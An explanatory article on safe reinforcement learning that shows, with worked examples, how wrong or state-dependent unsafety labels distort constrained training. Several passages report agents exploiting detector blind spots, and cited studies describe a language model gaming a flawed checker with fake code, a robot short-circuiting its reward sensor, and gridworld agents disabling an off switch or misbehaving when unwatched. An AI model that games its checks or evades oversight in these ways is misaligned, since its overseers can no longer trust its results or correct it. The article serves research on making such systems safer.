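# How reinforcement learning agents are told what is unsafe, and what happens when the signal is wrong

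## How safe reinforcement learning uses an unsafe-state signal

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can do damage, such as those that control cars, power grids, or robots working near people. It usually gives the agent a second signal, alongside the reward, that marks what is unsafe. This signal may come from a few lines of code in a simulator, a person with a stop button, or another trained model, and any of these can be wrong.

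A robot that carries parcels along pavements must not hit people. Its *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment: position, speed, camera and lidar readings, and distance to the doorstep. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *policy* is the rule, nearly always a neural network, that turns a state into a probability for each possible action, and training changes the policy. One run from depot to doorstep is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. If the robot learns only from a reward of 1 for every metre of progress, it will drive into a bus queue that lies on the shortest route, because the reward does not take pedestrians into account.

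An *unsafety label* supplies the missing information by marking a state, an action or a whole trajectory, usually with 1 for unsafe and 0 otherwise. The person, program or model that produces the labels is the *detector*. In the robot example, the detector outputs 1 whenever it finds a person within half a metre of the moving chassis. Most commonly, the learner then receives a *cost* of 1 for that step, separate from the reward.

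### The constrained Markov decision process

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the OpenAI paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, gives two reasons against the simpler method of subtracting a penalty from the reward. First, a designer who wants to limit the number of close passes per trip cannot work out beforehand which penalty will achieve that limit. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty takes no account of safety during training, even when the final policy is safe. The paper adds that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower count no longer makes the system usefully safer. A threshold captures this because it does not push the agent to keep lowering the count, as a penalty does.

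The standard model that keeps the two numbers apart is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the field takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a *budget* d. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under the policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

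maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A task can have several cost functions, each with its own budget. Many papers discount both total reward and total cost, so that later steps count less. Ray and colleagues used plain sums in their experiments. Their episodes had 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, which allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of the steps.

Since J_C is an expectation, the budget limits only the average cost. Nineteen trips with no close passes and one with 500 average 25 close passes per trip, which is within the budget.

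### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

A learner cannot simply search among the policies that satisfy the constraint, because it does not know in advance which ones do. Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a price. They look for the policy that maximises, and the number λ ≥ 0 that minimises, the expression

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the weight on cost. PPO-Lagrangian combines this multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the open-source library OmniSafe, the code for one round collects trajectories, adjusts the multiplier, updates the policy and then refits two *critics*, networks that predict future reward and future cost from a state.

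*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses a starting multiplier of 1.0, a step size of 0.035 and 20,000 steps per round. With these settings, the current policy drives the delivery robot for twenty episodes per round if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The learner adds up the labels in each episode, then averages the totals. In this example, the average is 40 and the budget is 25.

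The multiplier moves next, by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (mean cost − d))

which gives 1.0 + 0.035 × 15 = 1.525. Cost has become about half as expensive again. Had the mean been 10, the multiplier would have fallen to 0.475.

Then comes the policy. For every action in the batch the learner estimates a reward advantage A_R, meaning how much more reward followed than is usual from that state, and a cost advantage A_C, defined in the same way for cost. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives the combination that PPO works on:

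(A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ)

Suppose that cutting through the bus queue has a reward advantage of 2.0 and a cost advantage of 1.5. At the old multiplier, the combined score is (2.0 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.25. This is positive, so the update would make the shortcut more likely. At the new multiplier, the score is (2.0 − 2.29) / 2.525, or about −0.11, so the update makes the shortcut less likely. Only the multiplier changed between the two calculations. Spoor and colleagues trained each policy for 35 million steps, or 1,750 such rounds.

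In this round, the average number of labels per episode changes λ, which scales the penalty for every action. The labels' positions in the trajectory determine which actions get a high penalty.

When the labels were right, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's average overshoot of the cost budget across the eighteen constrained Safety Gym environments was less than 3% of ordinary PPO's, and its reward was about a quarter of ordinary PPO's. Results also depend heavily on the size of the budget. On a task where a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, Spoor and colleagues measured a final cost of 25.5 and a return of 22.8 with a budget of 25. With a budget of 10, the cost was 9.1 and the return only 6.6. A variant with a different rule for adjusting the multiplier ended at a cost of 27.5 under the same budget of 10, and they note that Lagrangian methods are not designed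 to enforce limits strictly.

Part of the problem is that the multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, described how cost oscillates and overshoots during training, and damped the swings with a controller of the kind used in thermostats. The problem remains, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for it. In driving tasks, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) traces unstable training to a multiplier that grew rapidly after violations and magnified the policy updates, though it used only one random seed. All these results come from simulation, so the swings don't indicate wrong labels. Any damage from wrong labels has to be distinguished from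 swings that occur without them.

### Three ways a label can act on the learner

When a label is used as a cost, the agent can still act unsafely but incurs that cost. Designers who find this too lenient can use the same label in two other ways.

One use of the signal is to block unsafe actions before they cause harm. A *shield* checks each command the policy proposes and, if it judges the command unsafe, replaces it with another, such as braking. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns of an easy recording error: the critic has to learn from the action the robot executed, because that action produced the outcome. Suppose the policy proposes full speed towards a pedestrian and the shield brakes. If the training record pairs "full speed" with the harmless result, the critic's estimated value of full speed near pedestrians goes up. Bista also notes that a policy trained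 with a shield may come to rely on it, while a policy that is given a shield only after training may never learn to behave safely on its own.

Blocking an action also requires a safe alternative. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, assume that the agent has at least one policy that is always safe, and suggest that a cleaning robot could stay where it is. Staying still would not be safe for a delivery robot halfway across a road.

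The other use of the signal is to end the episode. After an unsafe label the agent receives no more reward, so it loses whatever it would have collected on the rest of the trip, which is a lot near the depot and almost nothing at the doorstep. This method needs no multiplier. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that the best policy for the shortened problem is also the best policy for the original CMDP, provided that the reward after termination is low enough. This condition matters because some rewards make ending the episode better than continuing. If the robot's reward is −1 for every second on the road and 300 seconds remain, continuing is worth −300 and ending the episode is worth 0, so the robot maximizes its reward by hitting somebody soon.

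In principle, the episode should end only when the accumulated cost exceeds the budget. Sun and colleagues mostly use a stricter approximation, ending it at the first violation, and acknowledge that this fails on tasks that no agent can complete without some cost. Ending episodes early also keeps the agent close to where it started, so it sees little of the environment.

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a four-legged robot under more than sixty constraints. In simulation, a policy that lost all future reward at any violation earned no reward. The paper's method instead removes a share of future reward that depends on how bad the violation is. Each violation gives a number δ between 0 and 1, larger for worse violations, and the learner multiplies all rewards from that step onward by 1 − δ. With δ = 0.25, a close pass would reduce everything the delivery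 robot could still earn on that trip by a quarter, and the robot would still gain by backing away. The walking robot learned its task this way and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time in simulation. The method also produced policies that ran on the physical robot. It requires a measure of how bad each violation is, which a signal of only 0 or 1 does not provide.

### The ways a label can be wrong

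Five terms cover the errors.

| Term | Meaning | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A safe state labelled unsafe | The detector takes a mannequin outside a clothes shop for a person |
| Miss | An unsafe state labelled safe | A child steps out from behind a van and the detector outputs 0 |
| Noisy label | A label that is wrong with some probability | In rain, the camera gives the wrong answer on one frame in twenty, at random |
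| Delayed label | A label that arrives after the step that caused the danger, or covers many steps at once | A pedestrian complains in the evening, and the operator marks the whole trip unsafe |
| Misspecified label | A label that reliably measures something other than the danger it is meant to mark | The half-metre rule counts a crawl past the customer at the door, and ignores a pass at full speed 60 centimetres from a toddler |

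Noise, delay and misspecification are faults in how labels are produced, and each can cause both false alarms and misses, which are errors in individual labels. Which fix works depends on the fault. Averaging over several frames reduces random noise but does not correct a misspecified label. A better camera would only help the detector apply the half-metre rule more accurately. Delay can also create noise. If the operator marks all 1,000 steps of a trip as unsafe because of one bad moment, the learner receives one correct label and up to 999 false alarms.

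### The cost function as a given

Most published problem statements leave no room for any of this because they define the cost function as part of the problem. In Safety Gym, the simulator returns a cost with every observation, which by default is 1 "if the agent has done the unsafe thing" and 0 otherwise. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, still provides the cost equations for each task and sets the safety thresholds in a configuration file. Bennett and colleagues, reviewing earlier methods, complained that some "assume a safety function is fully known", while others need numerical feedback or a person who watches every action live. A simulator can easily meet the first assumption because it holds the exact position of every object, but nobody has that information about a real pavement.

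The assumption hides the fact that the calculation in the round above has no term for whether the robot endangered anyone. The agent learns from the labels, which move the multiplier and shape the policy. When training succeeds, the expected number of labels is within the budget, but the number of dangerous moments can differ from it by an amount that depends on the labeling errors. The usual test does not expose this gap, because researchers score the finished policy with the same cost function that trained it. For example, Safety Gym's first constrained Goal environment contains a vase, which represents something fragile, but assigns no cost to hitting it, so an agent could smash the vase in every episode without worsening its safety record.

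Ray and colleagues responded to the objection that a badly designed cost function only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They argued that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot's job is. This is plausible, but their experiments used only hand-written costs and did not test it.

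Some later work drops the known cost function. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. The reward, travel time, is easy to write down, but a cost that covers aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes is hard to write because it depends on every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene and because people disagree about what counts as risky. The method therefore keeps the budget fixed and learns the cost from an evaluator's labels. However, the analysis assumes that the evaluator judges by a true underlying cost function and marks every stretch that contains an unsafe state. Bennett and colleagues also assume labels without errors, since their labeller returns the true answer to every query.

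## How wrong labels change the learned policy

Many experiments deliberately exclude label errors. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a method that learns from recorded trajectories, takes its unsafety labels from the benchmark's own cost function so that a labeller's mistakes cannot confound the test of the algorithm. The labels for a robot on a real pavement do contain mistakes. A few lines of algebra give the exact effect of the simplest kind of error. Errors that depend on where the agent is can do much more damage, and the overall error rate is a poor guide to how much.

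### A uniform error rate changes the budget

Suppose the detector errs at random, with the same probabilities everywhere. Let a be its false-alarm rate on safe steps and b its miss rate on unsafe steps. A safe step then produces a label of 1 with probability a, and an unsafe step does so with probability 1 − b. If c is the true cost of a step, either 0 or 1, one line covers both cases:

expected label = a + (1 − a − b) c

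Summing over an episode with a fixed number of steps T gives

expected labels per episode = aT + (1 − a − b) J_C

The learner has no access to J_C, so it keeps the number of labels within the budget d instead. As long as a + b is less than 1, rearranging gives the limit on true cost that it really enforces:

J_C ≤ (d − aT) / (1 − a − b)

The learner solves the right kind of problem, but with the wrong budget. False alarms use up part of the budget even if the robot does nothing unsafe, and misses let it take more unsafe steps within what remains. The following numbers assume 1,000 steps and a budget of 25.

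| False-alarm rate a | Miss rate b | Labels in a perfectly safe episode | Limit on true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 16.9 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 30 | No policy qualifies |

Because nearly all steps are safe, false alarms matter far more here than misses. One percentage point of false alarms uses up 10 of the 25 units, while one percentage point of misses moves the limit by about a quarter of a unit. At a false-alarm rate of d/T, here 2.5%, false alarms use up the whole budget. A designer with a stricter budget of one unsafe step per episode needs a detector that raises a false alarm on fewer than one safe step in a thousand.

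The errors can also cancel out. A detector with 1% false alarms and 39% misses enforces the intended budget of 25 exactly, because the false alarms add as many labels as the misses remove. Comparing only the average number of labels with the average number of dangers would not reveal these errors.

This algebra covers more than random flips. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, which is mainly an audit of a vision-language model used as a hazard detector, consider a learner that adds some extra signal u, with weight w, to the true cost. Suppose that for every possible policy the average of u is a straight-line function of the average true cost, αJ_C + β. They prove that adding the signal then has the same effect on the set of permitted policies as changing the budget to

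(d − wβ) / (1 + wα)

provided that 1 + wα is positive. Uniform label noise is the case w = 1, α = −(a + b) and β = aT. A signal that meets this condition may come from a large neural network, but the designer could get the same constraint by editing one number in a configuration file. Tetteh and Fleming add that the result concerns the permitted policies and not the course of training, which may still differ. Their experiments did not test whether any real score meets the condition.

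### What the multiplier does when no policy qualifies

If 3% of safe steps are wrongly labeled unsafe and the budget is 25 unsafe labels, even a robot that stays parked at the depot for 1,000 steps receives 30 on average, so no policy can meet the constraint.

The training algorithm does not report that false alarms alone keep the average cost at 30 or more, above the limit of 25. With a step size of 0.035, the PPO-Lagrangian update raises the multiplier on cost by an average of at least 0.035 × (30 − 25) = 0.175 per round, whatever the policy does. If the multiplier starts at 1, it passes 300 by the end of 1,750 rounds. Reward then has a weight of about 0.3% in the combined score that PPO optimises, so the policy is trained almost entirely to minimise cost. Because false alarms fall evenly on all steps, the policy can lower the count only by avoiding real danger, and the robot learns to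 stay at the depot.

Making the multiplier rise faster only gets the robot to the depot sooner. An engineer could easily try it anyway, because the training log shows the robot breaking its budget in every round, and the engineer may conclude that the penalty is too weak.

Misses have the opposite effect. They keep the count low, so the multiplier stays low and the penalty on dangerous actions stays small. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes a similar failure that can occur even with correct labels. If the critic's estimates of future cost are inaccurate, the multiplier may fluctuate or drift, and the policy keeps choosing actions with high reward and high cost because the penalty is too weak.

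### Why noise rewards ending early

The budget formula applies to episodes of fixed length T, but a real trip ends when the robot arrives, gets stuck or tips over. The expected number of false alarms is then the false-alarm rate a times the average episode length, which depends on the policy. The straight-line condition therefore fails, and the effect of noise is no longer just a change in the budget.

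Shorter episodes collect fewer false alarms. At a rate of 3%, a robot that never endangers anybody stays within the budget of 25 if its trips average no more than 833 steps. It may shorten them by taking a more direct route, which is harmless, but it may also become less cautious, because caution takes time. Waiting 200 steps for a gap in the traffic adds 6 expected false alarms, almost a quarter of the budget.

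The expected penalty grows with the multiplier. At λ = 10, every extra step adds 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 in expected penalties. If the rest of the trip would earn less than that per step, and driving into a ditch ends the episode without a penalty of its own, the agent gets a higher total by driving into the ditch. A reward of −1 for every second on the road would create the same incentive, but here nobody wrote it into the reward.

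Designs that end the episode at the first unsafe label are even more fragile. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the first false alarm comes after 100 steps on average, and the chance of completing 1,000 safe steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The robot would almost never reach the doorstep during training. Even at a rate of 0.1%, only 37% of safe trips would run to the end.

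### Correcting for known error rates

A learner that knows a and b can remove the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replaced each noisy reward with a corrected number whose average equals the true reward. For unsafety labels, their formula becomes

corrected cost = (label − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.03 and b = 0.1, the combination that left no permitted policy, a label of 1 now counts as a cost of about 1.115 and a label of 0 as about −0.034. In a perfectly safe episode of 1,000 steps, the 30 expected false alarms add about 33.4 and the other 970 steps subtract the same amount. The total averages zero, so the parked robot is back within its budget.

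For episodes of fixed length, raising the budget to aT + (1 − a − b)d, here 51.75, would have the same effect. The per-step correction works better when lengths vary, because it subtracts a for every step the robot takes. The robot then gains nothing by stopping early.

The correction makes the signal noisier. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/(1 − a − b)². A detector for which 1 − a − b is 0.5 may therefore need four times as much data as a perfect one, and the variance grows without limit as a + b approaches 1. In their experiments, which had errors in the reward and no budget to meet, the correction still raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

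When there is a cost budget, small mistakes in the assumed error rates can have a large effect on the correction. Suppose the engineer enters the correct miss rate of 10% but a false-alarm rate of 3% when the true rate is 2%. The learner then subtracts ten labels too many per episode and allows a true cost of up to about 36 instead of 25.

Wang and colleagues estimate the label error rates during training by combining repeated labels for the same state and action to infer the true reward. They restrict this method to tasks where the true reward for a given state and action never varies, because otherwise the learner cannot tell a wrong label from a real change in reward. Repeated labels also cannot reveal a consistent mistake, and they make the wrong answer look more certain.

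### The point at which learning reverses

All of these formulas contain the quantity 1 − a − b, which is negative when a + b exceeds 1. Unsafe steps are then labelled unsafe less often than safe steps are, so a learner that tries to reduce these labels will come to favour unsafe steps.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied this reversal in a language model that learned to write Python programs. Unit tests marked each program right or wrong, and the researchers flipped the marks at chosen rates. They measure the quality of the marks with Youden's index, which is the share of good programs marked right minus the share of bad programs marked right. For unsafety labels, the equivalent is 1 − a − b. Their mathematical model predicts that performance improves when the index is positive, drifts in no particular direction when it is zero, and steadily worsens when it is negative.

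The results followed that pattern. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% when trained with perfect marks, 18.6% with an index of 0.7, 13.4% with an index of 0, and 0.16% with an index of −0.1, just below the threshold.

When the index is above zero, the model predicts that noise only slows learning. An index of 0.5, for example, would roughly double the time needed but leave the final result unchanged. The experiments stopped after 1,410 updates and could not confirm that the final result stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty checkers, cites a counterexample in which the language model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the marks were flipped, although the index was still 0.4.

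A learner with a budget fails at much lower noise levels than this threshold suggests. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, no policy can meet the budget once the false alarm rate passes 2.5%, even though the index may still be above 0.9. The difference comes from the constant part of the noise. Rad and colleagues used an algorithm that scores each program against the average of its group, and Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting this average removes the constant. The cost advantage in PPO-Lagrangian also removes it, because it measures an action against what is usual from that state. But the multiplier is adjusted by comparing d with the raw number of labels, which still includes the constant. Uniform noise therefore leaves each policy update pointing in the right direction on average, but gives the safety penalty the wrong weight.

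Which kind of error does more harm also differs. At an index of 0.3, accepting 70% of the bad programs led to a final score of 14.6%, and rejecting 70% of the good ones led to 16.0%. Accepting a bad program corresponds to missing a danger, so misses did slightly more harm in that experiment. Under a tight budget, false alarms do most of the harm, because there are so many safe steps that can be wrongly flagged.

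### Most alarms can be false

The rarer unsafe steps are, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. Suppose that 1% of steps are unsafe, and that the detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the detector will on average catch 9 of the 10 unsafe steps and raise 49.5 false alarms on the 990 safe ones, so about 15% of its 58.5 alarms are real.

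Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because about 95% of this detector's labels are correct, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%. The robot's true cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but the learner counts 58.5 and raises the multiplier. A shield acting on the same alarms would brake unnecessarily about fifty times per trip.

As training makes the robot safer, a smaller share of the alarms are real. Once the robot takes only 1 unsafe step per episode, a tenth as many as before, the detector catches an average of 0.9 unsafe steps per episode and raises 50 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. Anyone who reviews alarms by hand at that stage will find that almost all of them are false, even though the detector has not changed.

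### Errors that depend on the state

Real detectors usually make more errors in some situations than in others. A camera may make more errors at a junction where the sun is low, and a person detector may miss people in wheelchairs more often if its training pictures contained few of them. A policy can learn to seek out or avoid the situations where errors are common, which it cannot do if errors occur at random.

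Consider a robot with two routes and a budget of 25.

| | Return | True cost | Share of unsafe steps missed | Labels received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 100 | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| Route B | 80 | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Both routes appear to be within the budget, so the multiplier falls to zero and the learner picks route A based on return alone. Route A's true cost is 40, but its logged cost is 12. With correct labels, a robot limited to one route would take B. A robot that could vary its route would take A on half its trips, for an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of 90.

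No change to the budget explains this behaviour. If we add a route C with a return of 90 and a true cost of 30, all of which the detector sees, the learner rejects C but accepts A, which has a true cost of 40. No single limit on true cost would produce that choice. Lowering the budget doesn't help either. At a budget of 11, the learner would still take A on half of its trips, and a budget low enough to rule out A entirely would also rule out the safe route B.

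Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums with decimal numbers and planted specific errors in the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and reached nearly the same accuracy as with a correct checker, somewhat later. Errors that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. In one test, the checker accepted every answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write fake program code with a made-up result, and according to Gupta and Joshi its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

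The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse completely even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start. In another of their tests, the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model produced, because the model had shifted to answers on which the checker's unchanged rule failed.

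The comparison with unsafety labels is limited, because a checker that accepts a wrong answer gives a reward, whereas a detector that misses a danger only omits a penalty. A blind spot in the detector does little harm if it lies on a route that leads to no reward, because the robot has no reason to go there. The dangerous blind spots lie on high-reward routes, like the one that an Atari agent came to exploit in the program meant to block its mistakes. If false alarms are common elsewhere, though, the robot is drawn even to a blind spot that offers no reward, because only there does it avoid being penalized.

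### Why a low error rate on the training data is not enough

An operator who measured the detector before training might have had no warning about route A. Suppose nine out of ten recorded trips followed route B and the rest followed route A. The trips average 13 unsafe steps, of which the detector misses 2.8, a miss rate of 22%. Only 0.28% of all its labels are wrong. Correcting for the 22% miss rate raises the estimated cost of route A from 12 to about 15, still well within the budget. The learner then switches to route A for every trip, where the detector misses 70% of unsafe steps.

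In a summary of a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas (2025) calls this kind of failure error-regret mismatch. A reward model is a network trained on examples to predict the true reward, and the analysis considers a policy that is optimal for those predictions. *Regret* is the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. The question is whether a small average error in the reward model on the training data guarantees a small regret.

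If the data include every state and action with some positive probability, a small enough error in the learned reward does, in principle, guarantee low regret. Lukas's bound on that error is proportional to the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. If the rarest one makes up a millionth of the data and the designer wants a regret below 0.1, then even in the most favourable case the bound requires an average error below about 7 in 100 million, as a fraction of the reward's range, which no practical training run achieves.

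For any fixed error threshold, the guarantee fails if some bad policy keeps to states and actions that make up a smaller share of the data than the threshold. A reward model can then assign huge rewards there and be accurate everywhere else, so that its average error is tiny but it ranks the bad policy highest. Collecting different data does not always solve the problem. Suppose the threshold is 1% and there are a hundred bad policies that have no states and actions in common. At least one of them must account for no more than 1% of the data, so it remains open to exploitation. Language models are usually trained with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, but Lukas proves that the guarantee still fails if the original model gives bad answers a low enough probability.

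The same argument applies to a cost model. For a given multiplier λ, the learner maximises reward minus λ times predicted cost, so underestimating a cost raises this objective just as overestimating a reward does. If one in ten thousand steps in the training data takes place on a tram crossing, predicting zero cost there barely lowers the cost model's test score.

These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Lukas expects neural networks to do better than the worst case and leaves open how much of the trouble seen in practice has this cause. There is some evidence that errors do shift as the theory requires. Gupta and Joshi report on a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That comparison was between different models, not stages of one model's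 training, and they note that nobody has yet directly measured how often a policy in training finds errors it can exploit.

### Corrupted reward channels

The problem would remain even if the learner knew that some of its signals were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that sees a distorted version of the true reward, where the distortion depends on the state. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

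They first prove that without assumptions about the distortion, no agent can do well in every world. For every world there is another in which both the true rewards and the distortion are reversed, so the agent observes the same thing in both. For example, a quiet junction with no labels may be safe, or it may be deadly and also blind the camera. An agent that behaves well in one world behaves badly in the other. As a result, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest regret possible.

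Everitt and colleagues next considered easy environments, where the agent can reach every state, can stay wherever it likes and finds high rewards in many places. They allowed at most two corrupt states. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can end up with nearly the worst possible result, an average regret of 0.99 per step if there are 100 states where corruption might occur. A more careful agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, can do equally badly. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

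The difficulty is that the agent learns about a state only while it is there. The delivery robot has to judge the junction from images its camera takes there, with the sun in the lens. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can also judge each state from elsewhere. It needs either one viewpoint that is certain to be reliable or more than twice as many viewpoints as there can be corrupt states, so that a majority vote gives the correct answer. With two corrupt states, it needs at least five viewpoints. For the robot, a fixed street camera or a person who reviews recordings at the depot could provide another viewpoint, as long as whatever interferes with the robot's camera does not affect them too.

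Where no second viewpoint exists, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes *quantilisation*, in which the agent chooses at random among the states that look good instead of taking the best one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret in the easy environments is at most about 0.06. The method relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and on the agent being able to stay where it is, which the paper acknowledges is seldom true outside toy problems. Some risk also remains. A fleet that chooses at random among twenty routes, one of which has a blind spot, still sends about one trip in twenty through it.

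*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) tested a different assumption, that true rewards change gradually from one square of a grid world to the next, so a sudden spike indicates a corrupt square. The tests used two small grid worlds where a few squares displayed a reward of 11 but were really worth 6. PPO trained on the displayed rewards collected 73 displayed points but only 48 true points. PPO trained on the true rewards collected 64. When an algorithm found the spikes and replaced their values with cautious estimates, PPO reached 64 true points without access to the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes.

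The assumption that correct labels change smoothly does not fit danger to pedestrians well. The true label can change from 0 to 1 when a pedestrian takes a single step off the kerb, so a sudden change does not indicate an error. A blind spot produces an unbroken run of zeros, so checking for smoothness would not reveal the error.

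## Experiments that corrupt the signal on purpose

To measure the effect of wrong labels, a researcher needs the true labels to score the final policy and a corrupted copy for training. Games and simulators can supply both, but most such experiments corrupt the reward. Only one experiment described here adds errors to the labels used to learn a constraint's cost, and it does not measure the resulting policy.

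### False alarms in small grid games

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of small grid games, each built around one safety problem. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance score also counts harm that the reward leaves out. Gallego (2026) used five of these games in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* to test whether a language model can work out the hidden harm from unsafety labels alone.

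Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, this learner never changes the model's weights. The model plays three episodes and receives a warning for each dangerous step. It then writes a short list of rules, such as never to enter a certain square, which is added to its prompt for the next three episodes. Each run has three such rounds. A warning is a single bit, so it doesn't indicate what went wrong or how badly. Formally, the aim is to maximize reward while keeping the expected number of warnings at zero, which is a CMDP with a budget of zero.

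With correct warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with a median of zero warnings in all five games. Gallego then added false alarms on 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of safe steps, while every dangerous step still produced a warning. Gallego told the model in the prompt that warnings might occasionally be wrong, but not how often. With these false alarms, no policy can meet a budget of zero warnings, so a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. A language model has no multiplier and can disregard warnings that do not recur.

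| Game | Unsafe behaviour | True score if safe | True score if unsafe | True score with 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays stuck | 43 | 35 | 35 |
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that disables interruption | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden square when nobody is watching | 41 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
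| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that makes later moves random | 44 | −4 | 44 |

Gallego reports an average loss of 15% at the highest noise level, but he divides each score by the score with correct warnings, which understates the damage. In Side Effects, the score fell from 43 to 35, a loss of 19%. Gallego describes the result as a partially safe policy, but 35 is also the score for pushing the box into the corner every time. In Absent Supervisor, the score of 17 is also what the fully unsafe policy gets. On a scale where the unsafe policy scores 0 and the safe one scores 1, the scores for two games fell to 0 and three stayed at 1, an average loss of 40%.

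Two of the three games in which the agent still did well under noise are weak evidence that it filtered the noise out. In Boat Race, Claude went the right way round even with a fixed prompt and no warnings. In Whisky & Gold, the agent could learn to avoid the whisky from the reward alone, because an agent that drinks it moves at random and rarely reaches the goal. Off Switch is the only game in which the agent needed the warnings and still learned from them at 50% noise.

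In Boat Race, the score fell to −10 at 5% false alarms but, oddly, recovered at 10% and above. If the other four games were unharmed at 5%, as the reported thresholds imply, the average loss across all five games was 30% at that rate, twice the loss at 50%. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms can mislead the agent about which actions are dangerous without leading it to treat the warnings as unreliable. At higher rates, the agent wrote stricter rules for itself, such as treating an action as dangerous only if it drew a warning at the same position in at least two episodes.

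That rule cannot explain good results at 50% noise. If the agent repeats the same plan in three episodes, the chance that a safe step draws at least two false alarms is 0.7% at 5% noise and 2.8% at 10% noise, but 50% at 50% noise, so the rule would mark half of all safe steps as unsafe. A better filter would treat an action as safe after a single repeat without a warning, which is proof only because this detector never misses a danger. Even at 50% noise, a safe action has only a 1 in 512 chance of drawing a warning in all nine episodes of a run.

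Chance may also explain the dip. Each setting had three runs, each with different random numbers. The agent also went the wrong way round in some noise-free runs, including one with a correct warning per episode instead of per step. Going the wrong way earned less visible reward, −5 instead of 10, so the agent seems to have misunderstood the game. The fall in Absent Supervisor could be chance too. The noise comparison starts from a score of 41, but in the paper's main results, the same model with correct warnings has a median score of 25 and a range of 17 to 41.

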